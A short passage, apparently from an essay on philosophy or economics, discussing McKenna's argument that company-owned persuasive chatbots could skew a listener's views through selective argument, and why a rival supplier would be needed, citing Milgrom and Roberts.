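McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which the systems offer genuine reasons for conclusions that their owners believe. A listener could still end up with a distorted view, even if every argument passed a fact-check, because nobody had paid to develop the opposing arguments. Asking her chatbot for the opposing case would not solve this if the same company had decided which opposing cases were worth making. She would need a rival supplier with different interests, as Milgrom and Roberts's result requires, and the rival's system would have to argue about as well.
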